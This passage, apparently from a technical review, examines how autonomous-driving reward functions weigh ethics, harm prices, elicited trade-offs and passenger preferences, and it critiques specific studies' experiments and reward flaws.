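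The most useful result for designers is that the philosophers' theoretical leanings made no detectable difference to how much character, conduct and outcome affected their ratings. A questionnaire had sorted them by whether they leaned towards virtue ethics (which judges people's character), deontology or utilitarianism. The Bradley-Terry credences require a designer to infer a theory from a judgement, which isn't possible if people with different theories make similar judgements. The evidence is limited, because only 37 participants fell into the deontological group and the largest group agreed strongly with statements from all three theories.

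### Two raters and a learned reward

Mbrice and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a reward directly, without assigning credences. Their system, the Ethical Decision Head, takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Raters see two possible courses of events and pick the more ethical one. A neural network then learns to score actions so that the preferred course tends to have the higher total score. The full reward weights this learned score at 0.7 and a hand-written safety score at 0.3.

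Mbrice and colleagues trained the agent on 160 scenarios and tested it on 40, using two sets of correct answers. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, so a program that ignored the scene could get full marks. They present the agent's success on the Kantian set only as a check that training worked. The utilitarian answer was whichever action injured the fewest pedestrians. Across all 200 scenarios, that meant swerving left in 100, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40.

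The agent chose the utilitarian action in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios with human feedback, whereas its accuracy without feedback peaked at 90.3 per cent. Mbrice and colleagues attribute the gap to the raters' preference for inaction or self-sacrifice over redirecting harm, and conclude that the agent learned ethics as people practise it.

The agent's mistakes suggest a more mundane explanation. It did not swerve left in any of the 200 scenarios, although it did swerve right, and swerving left would have been correct in half of them. A dislike of redirecting harm would explain why an agent stays on course too often, but not why it avoids only one side of the road. Mbrice and colleagues report that the learned reward fitted noise in the ratings, and having only two raters does little to prevent that. The 90.3 per cent is also the best figure reached during training, so the comparison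 probably makes the version without feedback look better than it is.

The experiment still shows how much depends on whose answers count as correct. The team wrote a rulebook for utilitarian choices and asked two students with no training in ethics what they thought was right. Low agreement between the students' answers and the rulebook is a failure only if the designer wanted the rulebook's answers. Knox and colleagues raise the same difficulty about learned rewards in general, since there is no apparent way to check one without already knowing what the reward should be.

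### Asking for exchange rates

A more direct approach is to ask people how much of one thing they would give up for another. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to do this without running a simulator. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of things to measure. The software then generates pairs of drives, each described only by its totals on that list, and asks which is better. The drives in each pair differ in at most two respects, so each answer gives information about a single exchange rate.

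Suppose the list contains hard braking and travel time. Drive A takes 10 minutes with two hard stops, and drive B takes 13 minutes with none. Someone who prefers B treats a hard stop as worse than 1.5 extra minutes. If the same person wouldn't accept 4 extra minutes to avoid one hard stop, they treat a hard stop as equivalent to between 1.5 and 4 extra minutes. The software next asks about the pair of drives whose ranking varies most across the weights that still fit the answers.

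Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, including controlling a group of automated cars on a motorway. They started from a known reward function, had a language model describe it in words, and had a model answer the questions from that description. They then compared how the learned reward and the original ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

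| Target reward for the motorway | Description given | Learned from comparisons | Written directly by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed only | Realistic | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Speed, following distance and smoothness | Realistic | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Speed, following distance and smoothness | Very detailed | 0.20 | 0.17 |

On the motorway task, the method worked when there was nothing to trade off. With three aims, it did little better than chance, even when the description gave exact exchange rates. It did much better on a task about insulin doses, so the motorway result does not rule out the approach. The result is still a concern for harm dimensions, because they involve conflicting aims.

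In the realistic description, the goal is a "sweet spot" between speed, smoothness and safe gaps. Many people would put it that way, but the phrase doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. No person answered the questions in these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could reason sensibly about invented drives.

The target reward itself can score a crash higher than a step without one. A step with a collision scores 0, but penalties for harsh acceleration and close following can push other steps below 0. For example, a step that earns only 0.1 for speed in slow traffic and loses 0.3 for harsh acceleration scores −0.2. A method that recovered this reward perfectly would also reproduce this fault.

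### Putting a price on harm

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add the terms without separate weights. The reward would be the change in expected net profit across everyone affected by the drive. They propose this as a research direction and do not build such a reward.

The weight for deaths can come from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million for 2020 and revises it regularly. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

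For property damage, the crash costs that Kraus and colleagues use include $7,100 for a crash without injuries. Suppose the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour. At one point per dollar, the weights are:

| Outcome | Points | Equivalent to one death |
|---|---|---|
| One death | −11,600,000 | 1 |
| One crash without injuries | −7,100 | 1,634 crashes |
| One hour of delay | −20 | 580,000 hours |

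Slowing down for 10 seconds then loses about 0.056 points, so the car should slow down whenever doing so lowers the chance of killing somebody by more than 1 in 209 million. Most published driving rewards imply a far less cautious threshold.

The choice of official figure still matters a great deal. Kraus and colleagues put the cost of a death at $1,869,000, about a sixth of the department's value. Figures of that size usually cover lost wages, medical bills and similar costs, but not what people would pay to stay alive. Using the $1,869,000 figure would lower the exchange rate from 1,634 minor crashes per death to 263.

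Other harms have no ready price. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost in court and even prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. A fine also leaves out costs to other people, including the cost of enforcement. If a reward function penalized a violation only by the amount of the fine, the car would break the law whenever the time saved was worth more than the fine.

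A stronger objection is that some harms should not have a price. The value of a statistical life measures what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. It doesn't follow that a company may impose a risk on a pedestrian because its passenger gains more than the pedestrian loses, especially when nobody compensates the pedestrian. Willingness to pay also rises with wealth, so separate values for different groups would protect the rich better. A single national value avoids that inequality but doesn't answer the objection to pricing some harms.

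Defenders of pricing can reply that every set of fixed weights already contains an exchange rate between deaths and delay, and that a published figure is easier to challenge than a hidden one. That justifies calculating the price, but not relying on it alone. If a trip is worth $1 per kilometre and death is the only harm, driving is worthwhile under the indifference test even for a car that kills one person every 11.6 million kilometres. American traffic causes roughly one death per 130 million kilometres, so a designer who relied only on prices would accept a car about eleven times as deadly. A designer could instead use prices for repairs, fuel and time, and set a separate limit on the risk of injury.

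### What passengers may choose

The passenger should plausibly choose some of the weights. A person with a bad back may want a smoother ride, and someone late for a train may want a faster one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) presents a single policy that takes the passenger's weights for speed, comfort, fuel efficiency and aggressiveness as input. The passenger can change these weights during the drive, and the policy does not need retraining.

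A fixed core reward covers collisions, leaving the road, lane keeping and speed limits, and passengers can't alter it. In CARLA, a higher speed weight raised the average speed, and a higher comfort weight reduced jerk. The aggressiveness weight rewards hard acceleration and fast turning. Surmann and colleagues leave traffic lights out, so the tests do not show whether an impatient passenger's settings would make the car more likely to run a red light.

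The influence of a fixed collision penalty depends on the size of the other reward terms. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026), passengers can ask aloud for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or a stop. A collision loses 50 points in both the fast and comfortable modes, but each one-second step at the speed limit earns 3 points for speed in the fast mode and 1.5 in the comfortable mode. The collision penalty is therefore half as large relative to the speed reward when the passenger asks for a fast ride. Counting only these two terms, a collision cancels the reward from about 17 seconds of driving at the limit in the fast mode and 33 seconds in the comfortable mode.

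Braoui and colleagues tested each mode in 25 simulated drives on a road with one lane in each direction.

| | Fast | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (m/s) | 4.51 | 4.40 |
| Average time gap to the vehicle ahead (s) | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Collisions | 0 | 0 |

The fast mode raised speed by 2.5 per cent and more than halved the gap to the vehicle ahead. It is unclear whether this endangered anyone, because 25 drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11 per cent.

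The stop command has a more serious gap. Its reward gives 2 points for standing still, deducts 50 for holding speed or accelerating, and has no term for collisions or traffic rules. The agent's input describes the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and pedestrians but not the vehicle behind. If a passenger orders a stop with a lorry close behind, the agent can't detect the lorry, and the reward has no penalty for a collision with it. The command is meant for emergencies, when stopping may well be worth some risk, but the reward should still give some weight to the risk to the driver behind.

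Passengers should not be able to set the weights on injury to people outside the car, collateral harm or rule breaches, because they benefit from a faster trip while other people bear much of the risk. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and others in which people favoured utilitarian choices in general but resisted them when they or their families were affected. Passengers who could set the weight on their own safety would have the same motive to raise it, even at greater risk to pedestrians.

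The risk a passenger accepts for themselves can also affect other people. A parent who chooses a riskier ride also chooses it for the child in the back seat, and a crash that injures the passenger can injure others too. It is safer to let passengers set the weights for comfort, route and fuel use, as long as the car's behaviour towards other people stays within a limit.

The designer can enforce that limit on the car's behaviour as well as on the weights. In the parked-van example, the limit of 0.001 on expected harm rules out the faster pass, so a passenger who asks for speed still gets the slower one. If a passenger asks for comfort, the car may make the same slower pass with gentler steering, or it may wait behind the van.
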